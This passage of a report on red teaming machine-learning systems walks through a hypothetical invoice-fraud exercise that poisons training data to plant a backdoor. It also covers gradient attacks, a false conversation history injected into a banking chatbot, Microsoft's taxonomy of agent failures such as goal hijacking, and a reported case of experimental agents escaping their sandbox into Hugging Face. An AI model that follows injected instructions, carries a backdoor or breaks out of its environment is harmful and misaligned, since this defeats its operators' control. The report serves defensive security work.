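| 3 | 30 | Alteration of some records, so that the model will associate a chosen trigger with legitimate invoices | ML red team |
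| 4 | 54 | Scheduled retraining of the model | The company's own systems |
| 5 | 80 | Submission of an invoice containing the trigger, from a synthetic supplier | ML red team |

The synthetic supplier is a fictitious business the red team set up for the exercise. The exercise stops once the model approves the supplier's invoice, before any money moves. The trigger is something no real supplier's invoice would contain. Afterwards, the team restores the original records and the earlier version of the model.

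In Fabian's example, the specialists put the backdoor into the model themselves. Here they alter the data, and the model changes when the company retrains it. This requires less access, since the red team doesn't have to touch the model, but it makes the attack depend on the company's timetable. Between hours 30 and 54 the team can only wait, and the blue team has a full day to notice the altered records before they have any effect.

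Each stage depends on the one before it. The gang must take over an account before it can use its knowledge of ML, and it needs that knowledge to get a whole series of fake invoices past the model. Fabian told Help Net Security that reaching a realistic goal often takes several attacks, each bringing the team closer.

*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a real assessment with a similar structure, in which Mandiant's offensive team attacked a banking chatbot before its release. The team found an exposed interface and used an ordinary software flaw to take control of the database server. It also found that it could alter the record of the conversation on its way back to the bank's server, and inserted false messages that appeared to come from the system itself. The language model treated this false history as true and disregarded its main instructions,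 which let the team make unauthorised changes to accounts. The case shows why a team would want to test the database, the conversation record and the model together. However, Daniels and Muneer work at Mandiant, which sells such assessments, so they have a commercial interest in the findings. The chatbot's security was also only low to moderate, so the case can't show how a well-protected bank would fare.

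Stopping at an agreed point protects the company but leaves part of the attack untested. In Google's exercises, the team never accesses real customer data, even when it finds a flaw that would allow it to, and uses synthetic accounts instead. In the invoice exercise, the company learns that the model would approve the invoice, but not whether the person who releases payments would have looked up the supplier and questioned why it had no website.

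### Why simple methods often beat gradients

Much academic research on attacking models uses gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The *fast gradient sign method*, which Fabian and Crisp use in their example of the face-matching model, is one of the simplest ways to exploit it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original photograph, y is its correct label and L is the model's error. The gradient, ∇ₓL, has one value for every pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would increase the error and negative if it would reduce it. The method then changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. People may see no difference between x and the altered photograph, x′, but the model may mistake the person in it for someone else.

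Calculating gradients normally requires access to the model's internals, or a good substitute model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether criminals do this. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, in a sample of 100 pages that looked like deliberate evasion, the attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching a company's logo.

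This evidence could miss the most successful gradient attacks. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector classified with low confidence, and a highly successful attack could have made it classify a page as harmless with high confidence, which would have kept that page out of the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

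The paper's explanation of why attackers would prefer simple methods is more persuasive than the count. Part of the explanation is that other defences surround the model. Facebook's spam detector, for example, had four layers that mixed ML with other techniques. The upper layers blocked attacks that relied on sending large numbers of attempts, and few events reached the deep-learning model at the bottom. Even an attack calculated perfectly against that model would be of little use if an upper layer stopped it first. The system also delayed its response, so a spammer might not know which layer had stopped a message, or that a model was involved at all.

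The effort an attack takes matters too. Researchers often measure it by the number of queries an attacker sends to the model, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that people's time is more important. They looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who wants quick results might well prefer the third-place team's method.

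Academic papers rarely discuss such trade-offs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against ML, or defences against those attacks, among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

Microsoft's experience, described in the previous section, is consistent with this. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that gradient methods take a lot of computing power, and that the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts of a system. They recommend that red teams prioritise simple techniques and attacks on whole systems, because real adversaries are more likely to attempt them. They also think attacks that need a lot of resources are rare in practice because most models are still easy to jailbreak. If defenders make the easy methods fail, attackers will have more reason to put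 resources into better ones.

More recent research reaches different conclusions for different applications. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still judges gradient attacks impractical against models that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see the gradients or send test queries to such a system, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them as freely as pixels in an image. But the paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim about real attackers, so it isn't independent evidence of what criminals do.

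*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes using gradients to attack a malware detector in actual use. The gradients were effective at identifying the parts of a file most worth changing. The paper acknowledges that a real adversary might instead make random changes and keep the best ones. Such an attacker would follow much the same strategy with less guidance.

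Gradient-based attacks may also be getting cheaper for real attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought the main expense was the engineering, not the calculation, because an attacker needs a tool that can produce many different attacks without an obvious common mark. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, 2026) reports that AI has made custom attack tools cheap to produce. If this is right, one of the obstacles to using gradients outside the laboratory is getting smaller. It would still be sensible for an ML red team to begin with simple methods, but it should check from time to time whether attackers can now afford the difficult ones.

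### Persuading a model

Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacks on AI to social engineering because many of the simple methods that work on language models resemble confidence tricks. Attackers increasingly persuade the model to break its rules, or to act against the interests of the product or the user, rather than exploit a flaw in code as they would in a classic attack.

Mandiant's team attacked the banking chatbot by giving it a false account of what had already happened in the conversation, much as a fraudster might ring a clerk and refer to an agreement with the clerk's manager. Microsoft's team went further when it tested whether a leading language model could run scams. It wrote a prompt that assured the model no user would be harmed and included advice on persuasion techniques. It then connected the model to speech recognition and natural-sounding text-to-speech software so that the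 model could talk with people. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a proof of concept and give no figures for how many people it would fool.

The comparison is imperfect because someone who fails with a chatbot can often open a new conversation and try again, while a fraudster who fails with one clerk may find that the whole office has heard about it. It also fits some models better than others. If the invoice model only compares amounts, dates and suppliers, nobody can persuade it to do anything, and the only social engineering in that exercise may be deceiving an employee at stage 1.

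### Does the team invent its own enemies?

If threat intelligence is scarce, a red team has to fill the gaps with its own ideas, and people who specialise in attacking ML may imagine attackers who specialise in it too. The exercise will then show that the company is vulnerable to an attacker its own staff invented. The company spends money defending against an attack that no criminal has considered, and leaves a more ordinary weakness unfixed until the next budget.

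Fabian and Rosenblatt argue for red teaming because real attacks on AI are still rare. Defenders of traditional systems can learn from a long history of breaches, but for AI, exercises are one of the few ways to prepare. Fabian and Crisp claim that Google's early exercises helped the company anticipate some attacks that later appeared, although they don't say which. A company that waited for good intelligence would in effect be waiting for other companies to be attacked first. This is a fair reason to imagine some attacks in advance, but it doesn't help a red team choose which ones.

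By late 2026 there was much more evidence to choose from, most of it about criminals and spies who use AI as a tool. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers, who had mainly used AI to work more productively, had begun to deploy malware that used AI during active operations. Evidence of attacks *on* AI systems grew more slowly. As of February 2026, Google (2026) had seen no direct attacks on leading models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats, the well-resourced groups that security staff worry about most. However, it had stopped frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models through repeated queries.

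Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that attackers had still not made a breakthrough against the leading models and were attacking the software around them instead. Some distributed malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. In late March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models from different providers. The group stole passwords and keys from the affected systems and made money from them by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs.

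According to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026), attackers were pursuing companies' private models, source code and prompts by September. In November, Google described a suspected North Korean group that had altered the settings of Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, in its victims' code repositories. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that the assistant downloaded a malicious program when a developer started it.

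These cases support some parts of the invoice exercise better than others. Criminals take over staff accounts every day, and TeamPCP shows they can reach AI systems through ordinary compromises. None of the cases involves a gang poisoning a company's fraud model. The attack on a tax authority's face-recognition system, mentioned earlier, shows that criminals will attack an ML system if the attack pays enough, but those attackers didn't have to retrain the system. Stage 3 therefore rests on published research and the red team's judgement.

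The exercise can still be useful, but the team should tell the company which stages have precedents and which are guesses, perhaps by marking each one as seen in a real attack, demonstrated by researchers or expected by the team. The objection is strongest when every stage is a guess. In the invoice exercise only one important step is speculative, and the company would benefit from fixing the weaknesses at stages 1 and 2 even if no gang ever attempted stage 3.

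Nearly all this intelligence comes from Google, which sees misuse of its own Gemini models and the break-ins that Mandiant investigates. Google may miss attacks on companies that don't call Mandiant or don't realise someone has tampered with their model. It also sells security products, and launched an AI-based one alongside its November findings, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). A red team elsewhere should compare Google's account with its own company's incidents, which may be fewer but are relevant.

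### Which attackers will use agents first?

The attackers that red teams imitate are changing. In August 2026, Fabian predicted that groups working at scale would be the first to rely on AI agents. He named ransomware operators and *initial access brokers*, criminals who break into organisations and sell the access to others. These groups make money from volume and speed, so an agent that fails in some attacks is still worth using if it saves enough labour. Attackers who focus on specific targets have more to lose. An unpredictable agent might attract attention inside a network, expose an expensive tool or lose access that took months to gain, so Fabian expects these attackers to hesitate before giving agents critical parts of an attack.

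A case from the second quarter of 2026 fits the prediction about criminals. An attacker with suspected financial motives broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning for weaknesses and dealt with problems as they arose, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

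Spies have been less hesitant to use agents than Fabian's forecast suggests. In May, before Fabian published it, Google described a suspected China-linked group that used agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. By September, two other China-linked groups were experimenting with automated attack systems, though one had only tried to build one. Most of this was reconnaissance or experiment, so it doesn't contradict Fabian's narrower claim that careful attackers won't trust agents with the most delicate steps. But it suggests that a red team playing a state-backed group should use agents for preparation.

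In September Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, but in November it reported the first framework that could find and exploit vulnerabilities without a person directing each step. The framework, exploit_agent, compared software before and after a security update to work out what the update had fixed, then attacked systems that had not installed it. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes, however, that Google distinguished this from an intrusion that is autonomous at every stage. The article also reports that automated tools can leave recognisable traffic, which supports Fabian's point about noise.

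### Building an attacking agent

Fabian argues that red teams should build their own agents because defence against attackers who use agents is now the blue team's biggest blind spot. He recommends that a team start by automating one part of its next manual exercise, such as reconnaissance, initial access or movement from one computer to another, rather than building a complete autonomous attacker. The team keeps the result as a module, or "subagent", and adds another with each exercise. He thinks that after a handful of exercises, the team could connect the modules through an orchestrator, a program that coordinates them, and simulate a whole attack by agents.

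With this approach, each module is useful immediately, and the team can compare the module's work with what a person would have done. If a module fails, only one part of the exercise suffers. The team also doesn't have to guess what a complete criminal agent will look like, which helps because, as Fabian admits, there is little intelligence on what attackers are building. He expects that within six to 12 months, models that anyone can download and modify will match the hacking abilities that the leading models had in August 2026. If so, even the invoice gang could afford a capable agent.

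Fabian gives no results from an agent built this way, so there is no published evidence yet that his advice works. The agent may also go further than its owners intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their testing environment and used exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities to get into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A red team needs technical barriers around its agent, since instructions to stay within scope may not be enough.

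Bullwinkel and colleagues use their toolkit, PyRIT, to repeat attacks automatically, which helps them estimate how often a failure occurs, but they still rely on people to decide which risks matter and to design attacks on whole systems. In the invoice exercise, an agent could search internal documents for the location of the training records, but a person would first have to realise that a fraud gang might want them.

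An agent could also shorten the early part of the timeline. It might reach the records within minutes of taking over the account and alter them long before hour 30. The model would still not retrain until hour 54, so the altered records would sit in the company's database for longer. The gang would benefit from the extra speed only if it would otherwise have barely made the retraining.

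## How does it train the people who detect and respond to attacks?

When an ML red team plays the attacker, the blue team practises catching one. This is the sparring partner's role, and an exercise can fulfil it even if the attack fails. If the blue team removes the invoice gang within an hour, the company learns little about the fraud model, but it knows that an alert worked and that somebody responded to it.

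### Two kinds of exercise

Google runs several exercises at once. Most mainly test detection. In these, defenders can look up the red team's actions at any time, so an analyst who spots suspicious activity can quickly confirm that it belongs to an exercise, rather than spend hours chasing a simulated intruder while real ones are at work. In the other kind of exercise, the response continues after the alert, and the defenders have to identify, isolate and eject the attackers. This tests whether the whole process works.

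Detection exercises take up less of the blue team's time, so a company can run more of them. But they stop just before the hardest decisions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a red team that attacks other organisations at their request. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes an assessment in which defenders noticed someone using a powerful key at odd times on a server that managed many others. Cutting off the intruder would have meant shutting down the server, causing downtime for hundreds of systems. The few people at the organisation who knew about the assessment then confirmed that the intruder was CISA's team. This avoided the downtime, but nobody learned whether the managers would have approved a shutdown.

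### Deconfliction and the activity log

Deconfliction means checking whether suspicious activity comes from the red team or from a real intruder. The defenders usually ask one of the people who know about the exercise, whom CISA calls trusted agents. The answer has to cover the specific event. For a strange login, a useful answer would confirm that the red team used that account on that computer at that time. An analyst who hears only that there is an exercise this week could mistake a real intruder for the red team.

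The red team can answer so precisely only if it has recorded what it did. Google's rules of engagement require a detailed activity log, and Fabian and Rosenblatt give three uses for it. The log provides an audit trail, which protects live systems, data and the red teamers. It helps the blue team tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the two teams compare it with what the blue team detected and missed.

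An ML red team needs to record more than a classic one. Since a model's answers vary, the log should include the answer and the model version as well as the prompt. When the team alters training data, it should also record the original values, because someone will have to restore them.

Checking the log can also expose a real intruder. In a 2023 assessment of a US federal agency, CISA's team compared unexplained events with its own activity, because any event it had not caused might have come from a real adversary. Suppose the invoice company finds that 200 old records have changed, and the red team's log shows that it changed 180 of them. Someone needs to find out who changed the other 20. The cause may well be innocent, such as a clerk correcting addresses, but nobody should assume that just because an exercise is under way.

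### Covert exercises and purple teaming

Only a few people know about a covert exercise, so it tests what the defenders would do on an ordinary day. Purple teaming gives up that realism. The red team carries out a technique, the blue team looks for traces of it, and the two work on the detection together until it catches the technique.

CISA used both approaches at the federal agency, in an assessment that lasted about eight months. During the covert phase, its red team took control of the agency's Windows domain, the system that manages accounts and computers, and reached some of its most sensitive servers. The team then imitated less sophisticated attackers to attract attention. After five months, the security operations centre (SOC), which monitors alerts, had never asked whether any activity was the red team's and did not appear to be investigating it. CISA's team then told the SOC about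 the operation, and the two teams worked together for the remaining three months.

The red team met the agency's technical staff every week, but it did not give them the names of its files or the list of computers it had compromised. With that information, the defenders could have found this intrusion without getting any better at finding the next. The discussions revealed problems that the covert phase alone might have recorded only as missed attacks. Security software had caught several of the red team's tools, including its first phishing payload, but the staff's daily routine did not always include reviewing those alerts. System administrators had spent weeks investigating strange behaviour on the network without the SOC knowing. The red team had watched them and reinstalled its tools elsewhere.

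CISA reports "measurable improvements in response times" for known techniques but gives no figures, so it's impossible to tell how much the three months achieved. It also says the agency's defenders were used to catching their own red teams' methods, and a new attacker with different methods got past nearly all their detections. A small ML red team could easily cause the same problem, since two or three people will tend to reuse the tools and methods they know best. To avoid this, the team could vary its methods or invite an outsider to run an occasional exercise.

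A blue team that has never seen a poisoned dataset would probably learn more by starting with purple teaming. In a covert exercise, it would most likely miss the attack and might not have the records to work out why. Once the team has built some detections, a covert exercise can show whether they work when the defenders aren't expecting an attack.

### What happened when CISA tried to get caught

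CISA has published more detailed results from two assessments of organisations that run critical infrastructure. Each lasted about three months. After a covert phase, the red team carried out 13 "measurable events", actions that should provoke a response from a well-defended organisation. CISA (2023) covers an assessment carried out in 2022, and *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* covers the later one. Six of the events allow a fairly direct comparison:

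| Event | 2022 assessment | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of the internal network | No reaction | Defenders found a different tool and blocked one of the red team's domains, but did not report the scan |
| Sending out 1 GB of mock sensitive data | No reaction | A proxy probably stopped the first attempt, but a second attempt in 100 MB pieces succeeded |
| Creating an account with control of the domain | No reaction | The relevant alert was switched off |
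| Using an administrator's account to move to a central server | No reaction | No reaction identified |
| Placing a well-known malicious file on a central server | Antivirus software removed it | Security software removed it |
| Simulated ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it |

In 2022, ten of the 13 events produced no reaction. Besides the two successes in the table, defenders interrupted an attempt to collect information about the whole domain, isolated the computer responsible and sent it for forensic examination. These reactions are hard to reconcile with the advisory's summary, according to which the organisation failed to detect the red team even when the team tried to provoke a response. The overall result was still poor for an organisation that took security seriously. CISA's team found no easy way in among more than three million internet addresses,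 and failed to crack the passwords of any of the 610 service accounts it tried.

The later results look better but are harder to score. Some reactions were automatic. For instance, when the red team gave a new account administrator rights on a workstation, a standing policy removed the rights, but nobody was alerted. CISA's team could not see everything the defenders did and had no white team to help judge their response. The defenders also had an advantage at the start because CISA had officially warned them about the weakness its team used to get in, yet they took a week to declare an incident. Over several weeks they cut off much of the red team's access, leaving it with only four computers. The red team and the trusted agents then agreed that the defenders should only observe and report, so that the assessment could continue.

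The switched-off alert best shows the value of a sparring partner. The red team created the powerful account and nothing happened. When it discussed this with the trusted agents, they discovered that the organisation had an alert for this action but had disabled it. The organisation enabled the alert, the red team repeated the action, and this time the agents could send a screenshot of the alert on their dashboard. This small purple-teaming exercise fixed a serious gap with little effort.

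The two assessments show how human routines can undermine good tools, though neither involved an attack on a model and two organisations can't represent all the others. In the later assessment, security software stopped the red team's phishing payload and raised an alert that nobody read. An ML red team that begins with a stolen staff account tests the same kind of routines, so part of its exercise will have nothing to do with ML.

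### What ordinary monitoring misses

According to Fabian and Crisp, security staff can detect many attacks on AI in the same way as traditional attacks, but some, such as prompt attacks, may need several layers of defence. Detection depends largely on how the attacker reaches the model. Someone who copies a model's file must get into the company's storage, and ordinary access logs may reveal this. A prompt injection, however, can arrive in an email that an AI assistant is supposed to read, without a stolen password or malware.

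| Attack | What ordinary monitoring may show | Further records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model's file | Unusual access, or a large outgoing transfer | A list of who may read each model file |
| Imitating a model through queries | Heavy use by one customer | Each customer's queries and answers over time |
| Prompt injection | Often nothing | Prompts, documents the model read, its answers and its tool calls |
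| Poisoning data from inside the company | Unusual access to a database | Every change to the training data, with its author and the old value |
| Poisoning data on the public internet | Nothing | The source and collection date of each item |
| Replacing a model with a backdoored copy | Access to the file store | Digital fingerprints of approved models, and the data and code behind each |

*Defending AI Systems*, incident guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that attackers can compromise an AI system without touching the infrastructure beneath it. Investigators then need different evidence. As kkmookhey's *Incident Response* points out, their usual tools work on captured network traffic and copies of disks, whereas an AI incident may leave its traces in the model's standing instructions, the documents it looked up and the tools it used. Some of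 this evidence disappears after a session unless the company has arranged to keep it. Keeping it creates a security risk, because prompts often contain private information and a complete archive of them would attract thieves.

Chuvakin and Nguyen (2025), in another post from the *How Google Does It* series, explain how Google decides what to log. Before writing a detection, the security staff ask the people responsible for a system how it works and what could threaten it. They then check whether the existing logs would reveal those threats, and add more logging if necessary. Even so, people reviewing an incident almost always discover that useful information is missing.

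The same conversation could produce a good detection for the invoice model. The model's owner would know that people don't normally edit an invoice after the company has paid it. The blue team could set an alert for any change to a paid invoice, which would catch the red team's alterations without the blue team needing to know any ML. The alert might raise false alarms at first, because clerks sometimes correct old records. Google has the people who write alerts also respond to them, on the theory that they will improve the bad ones if they have to deal with them.

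### The invoice exercise from the blue team's side

The invoice exercise is covert and tests the whole response, so only the trusted agents know about it. At hour 8 an alert fires because a staff account has opened far more old invoices than usual. The alert waits in a queue until an analyst opens it at hour 32. The analyst decides that someone has stolen the account, closes it at hour 36 and marks the incident as resolved. Afterwards, the two teams put their records side by side:

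| Hour | Red team's log | Blue team's record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Took over the account | Nothing |
| 6 | Opened the training records | Nothing yet |
| 8 | No action | Alert fired |
| 30 | Altered some of the records | Nothing |
| 32 | No action | Analyst opened the alert |
| 36 | Lost the account | Account closed, incident resolved |
| 54 | Waited for the model to retrain | Routine retraining completed |
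| 80 | Submitted the fake invoice, which the model approved | Nothing |

The time to alert was 8 hours from the takeover. Triage, the wait before an analyst looked at the alert, took another 24 hours, and containment took 4 more, so the intruder had access for 36 hours. That would be respectable in many companies. Chuvakin and Nguyen put the industry average for the time an attacker spends on a network before detection at weeks, and claim that Google has reduced its own to hours.

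The alert's wait in the queue contributed most to the attack's success. The red team altered the records at hour 30, two hours before the analyst opened the alert. The analyst needed four hours to investigate and close the account, so opening the alert before hour 26 would have stopped the attack. To do that, the blue team had to cut its triage time from 24 hours to less than 18. Giving the blue team this target is more useful than telling it to be faster.

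The response removed the intruder but left the altered records in place. By hour 36 the red team no longer needed the account, because the company's own systems would retrain the model on those records and the fake invoice would arrive from outside like any other. Restoring the records in the 18 hours before the retraining would have stopped the attack before it reached the model. If the company kept a history of changes, the analyst could have identified the records by checking what the stolen account had changed. Instead, 44 hours after the blue team considered the incident resolved, the model approved an invoice for goods that nobody had delivered.

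In a detection exercise, the analyst would have checked the red team's log at hour 32, recognised the activity and stopped. The company would have learned that its alerts wait too long, but not that closing an account leaves altered data in place. This is a good reason to run at least some ML exercises to the end. The teams could follow up with purple teaming, in which the red team alters a copy of the records while the blue team checks that the new alert on paid invoices fires.

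### How do you repair a model?

After an ordinary account takeover, the blue team closes the account, removes any malicious software and restores the affected systems. A poisoned model needs further steps, taken in the right order.

The first step is to preserve evidence. DZone's *AI Incident Response Runbook* warns against restoring an earlier version before saving the current model, its instructions, its settings and the relevant logs. A company that rents a model from a supplier can't copy the model itself, but it can save everything else and note which version it was using.

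The company then has to stop relying on the model. It can have clerks check the invoices instead, or restore a version from before the poisoned training, which in the exercise means before hour 54. After a real attack, that date may be much harder to establish. At the federal agency, CISA's red team had falsified the dates on its files, and the investigators trusted those dates and misjudged the timeline of the intrusion. A company that made the same mistake could restore a model that already contained the backdoor.

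Next, the company should suspend retraining, repair the data (preferably from a backup that the intruder could not reach), train a new model and test it before use. If the company only restored the old model, the next scheduled retraining would put the backdoor back. If it only cleaned the data, it would still be using a model that had learned from the altered records. The company should also recheck every invoice that the compromised model approved.

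A standard accuracy test may miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model can behave normally on every invoice that lacks the trigger. In an exercise, the red team knows the trigger and can confirm that it no longer works. After a real attack, the blue team may never discover the trigger, so it would do better to compare the training data carefully with the backup than to rely on testing.

A prompt injection calls for a different response because it doesn't change the model, so restoring an earlier version would not help. The blue team can delete the malicious text from wherever the system reads it, remove access to any tool the system misused, and reverse whatever the system did, but the model may still follow similar text in the future.

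A *playbook*, a written procedure for one kind of incident, helps an analyst remember these steps. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026) includes sample playbooks for training-data poisoning and prompt injection, and a chart for assigning responsibilities in a SOC. The invoice analyst could have followed every step of a playbook for stolen accounts and still missed the altered records. A company could add one line to that playbook: if the account had access to training data, tell the model's owner before closing the incident.

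### Rehearsing without an attack

People can use tabletop exercises to practise the parts of a response that depend on who calls whom. CISA has run two such exercises on AI incidents with companies and other governments. More than 50 AI experts attended the first, on 13 June 2024, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). They worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate a response to a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for collaborating on such incidents.

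CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the aims of the exercises but no scores or response times. The exercises may well have improved the playbook, but they don't show that anyone would detect or contain a real incident faster. Tabletop exercises are better suited to finding out who has the authority to act. At the invoice company, for example, the participants might discover that the SOC can't stop the model's retraining and that the only engineer who can is on holiday.

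### Can people respond fast enough to agents?

In August 2026 Fabian listed three questions that defenders face now that attackers use AI agents:

- Can they distinguish the activity of employees' own AI agents from that of an attacker's?
- Is their detection close enough to real time to catch malicious agents?
- Do their corrective controls have to wait for a person to act?

The invoice company would struggle with all of them. Its alert fired because an account opened an unusual number of old invoices, but an accountant's AI assistant might do the same when preparing an annual report. Giving each assistant its own account and recording its task would make it easier to tell an attack from normal work. The delays are a bigger problem. Fabian warns that agents often achieve their goals before an analyst can review the alert, and this company's analyst took a day to open the one it received.

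Faster detection won't help much if the alert then waits in a queue. According to Chuvakin and Nguyen, Google generated about 97% of its security events through automated searches in early 2025, but then presented them to a person with a risk score and advice on where to look. This saves analysts a lot of work, yet the response still starts only when one of them is free.

Automating the response as well could have stopped the invoice attack. If the company's systems had suspended the account when the alert fired at hour 8, the red team would have lost access 22 hours before it altered anything. Even if an attacking agent altered the records before any alert, an automatic hold on retraining could still protect the model. But if an agent steals data, the company can't get it back by acting later.

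Automated response can also cause damage. It may lock out innocent employees, and an attacker who understands the rules could trigger them on purpose. If suspicious activity automatically switched off the fraud model, the gang might set off a false alarm just before sending its invoices.

Systems of several agents bring further risks. Microsoft's Project Perception has red agents that look for ways to attack a company, blue agents that prioritise them and write new detections, and green agents that build fixes. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* cautions that errors can cascade through such a system. It recommends detailed monitoring, strict limits on each agent's permissions and safeguards against irreversible actions. Microsoft's initial demonstrations dealt only with making web applications harder to attack, so they do not show that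 agents can handle a live intrusion or repair a poisoned model.

The invoice company could start by automating only actions it can easily undo, such as suspending an account for an hour or postponing a retraining. People would still decide whether to delete records or withdraw the model. The red team should test these controls with harmless activity as well as attacks. For example, it could have an ordinary AI assistant read a year's invoices to see whether the controls wrongly shut down the accounts department.

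## What data does it collect, and what can they show?

After the invoice exercise, the company has two logs, a timeline and several weaknesses to repair. Within a year, most people will have forgotten the details, and some who remember them will have left. As a data provider, the ML red team keeps the details in a form others can use, for example to repeat the attack on next year's model or to write a new detection. The team can also compare exercises, although this is much harder than it looks.

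### What a reusable record contains

The five headings under which Microsoft's team describes an attack (system, actor, TTPs, weakness and impact) also work for a permanent record. Bullwinkel and colleagues want the procedure to be detailed enough for somebody else to reproduce the attack, and they allow one attack to have several techniques, weaknesses and impacts. A record of the invoice exercise might look like this:

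| Heading | Entry for the invoice exercise |
|---|---|
| System | The fraud model, the invoice records that train it, and the scheduled retraining |
| Actor | A fraud gang outside the company, with one member who knows some machine learning |
| Tactics and techniques | Getting in with a stolen staff account; finding the training records; poisoning them to create a backdoor; getting a fake invoice past the model |
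| Procedure | The exact steps, the trigger and the list of altered records, in a restricted file |
| Weakness | A staff account can change invoices the company has already paid, and nobody checks the records before retraining |
| Impact | The model approved an invoice for goods that nobody delivered; the exercise stopped before payment |

Separating the weakness from the impact helps people notice when different attacks have the same cause. For example, the next exercise might show that an intruder can edit the delivery records used to train a stock-forecasting model. The impact would be empty shelves instead of a fraudulent payment, but the weakness would again be that nobody checks the records before retraining, so one repair might stop both attacks.

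The scheme also works when there is no attacker. In one case, Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias and recorded the actor as an average user. The team wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying their gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The weakness was bias in the model, and the impact was content that could reinforce stereotypes.

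Microsoft's headings cover the attack but not the defence. The invoice company would also want to know which stages the blue team detected and when, which version of the model the red team attacked, how many attempts failed, and who has to fix each weakness. Nobody can calculate how often an attack works without the failed attempts, though red teamers may be tempted to leave them out because they are dull to read.

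### From single records to patterns

According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, Microsoft's team had completed more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024; 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants). About three-quarters of the products were more than a bare model. DIGIT reports that the team carried out 67 operations in 2024 alone. If both sources count operations in the same way, probably more than half of the team's operations since 2021 took place that year.

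These totals measure activity. They don't show how many operations found something serious, how often defenders noticed the team, or how many weaknesses the product teams fixed.

Microsoft's list of the ways AI agents fail makes better use of the records. The team published the first version in April 2025, when it had to rely largely on interviews with practitioners, on threat modelling (working out in advance how somebody might attack a system) and on its own early experience. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven failure modes after 12 months of operations against agents in actual use:

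- Supply chain compromise: a plugin or other outside component gives the agent malicious instructions in ordinary language.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent towards a different goal.
- Trust escalation between agents: a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and the agent coordinating the work doesn't check.
- Visual attacks: something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for an agent that operates the computer.
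- Contamination of a session: material that an attacker introduces early in a long task influences the agent's later steps.
- Abuse of plugins and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools: an attacker exploits the trust that agents place in these connections.
- Disclosure of capabilities: the agent reveals internal details, such as the names of its tools, that help an attacker plan.

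According to Microsoft, the year's findings confirmed some of the earlier predictions, contradicted others and revealed failures that nobody had predicted. The announcement doesn't list the predictions that failed, although a list would have helped other teams still planning around them. It also gives no counts of how often the failures occurred, only phrases such as "high frequency". The team succeeded most consistently against controls that rely on a person's approval. Malicious text in outside content was the most reliable way into a system.

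The operations were one of four reasons for the update. The others were the rapid spread of open-source agents, the arrival of agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the growth of MCP, whose related software had 99 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in 2025. The new list therefore combines the team's findings with developments elsewhere, and readers can't tell how much each contributed to a particular category.

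Microsoft advises red teams to add the seven categories to a coverage matrix, a table with one row for each product and one column for each type of failure. Even a mostly empty table is useful, because it can show that an agent has no findings only because nobody has tested it. A manager might otherwise assume the agent is safe.

### Why the data are "qualitative"

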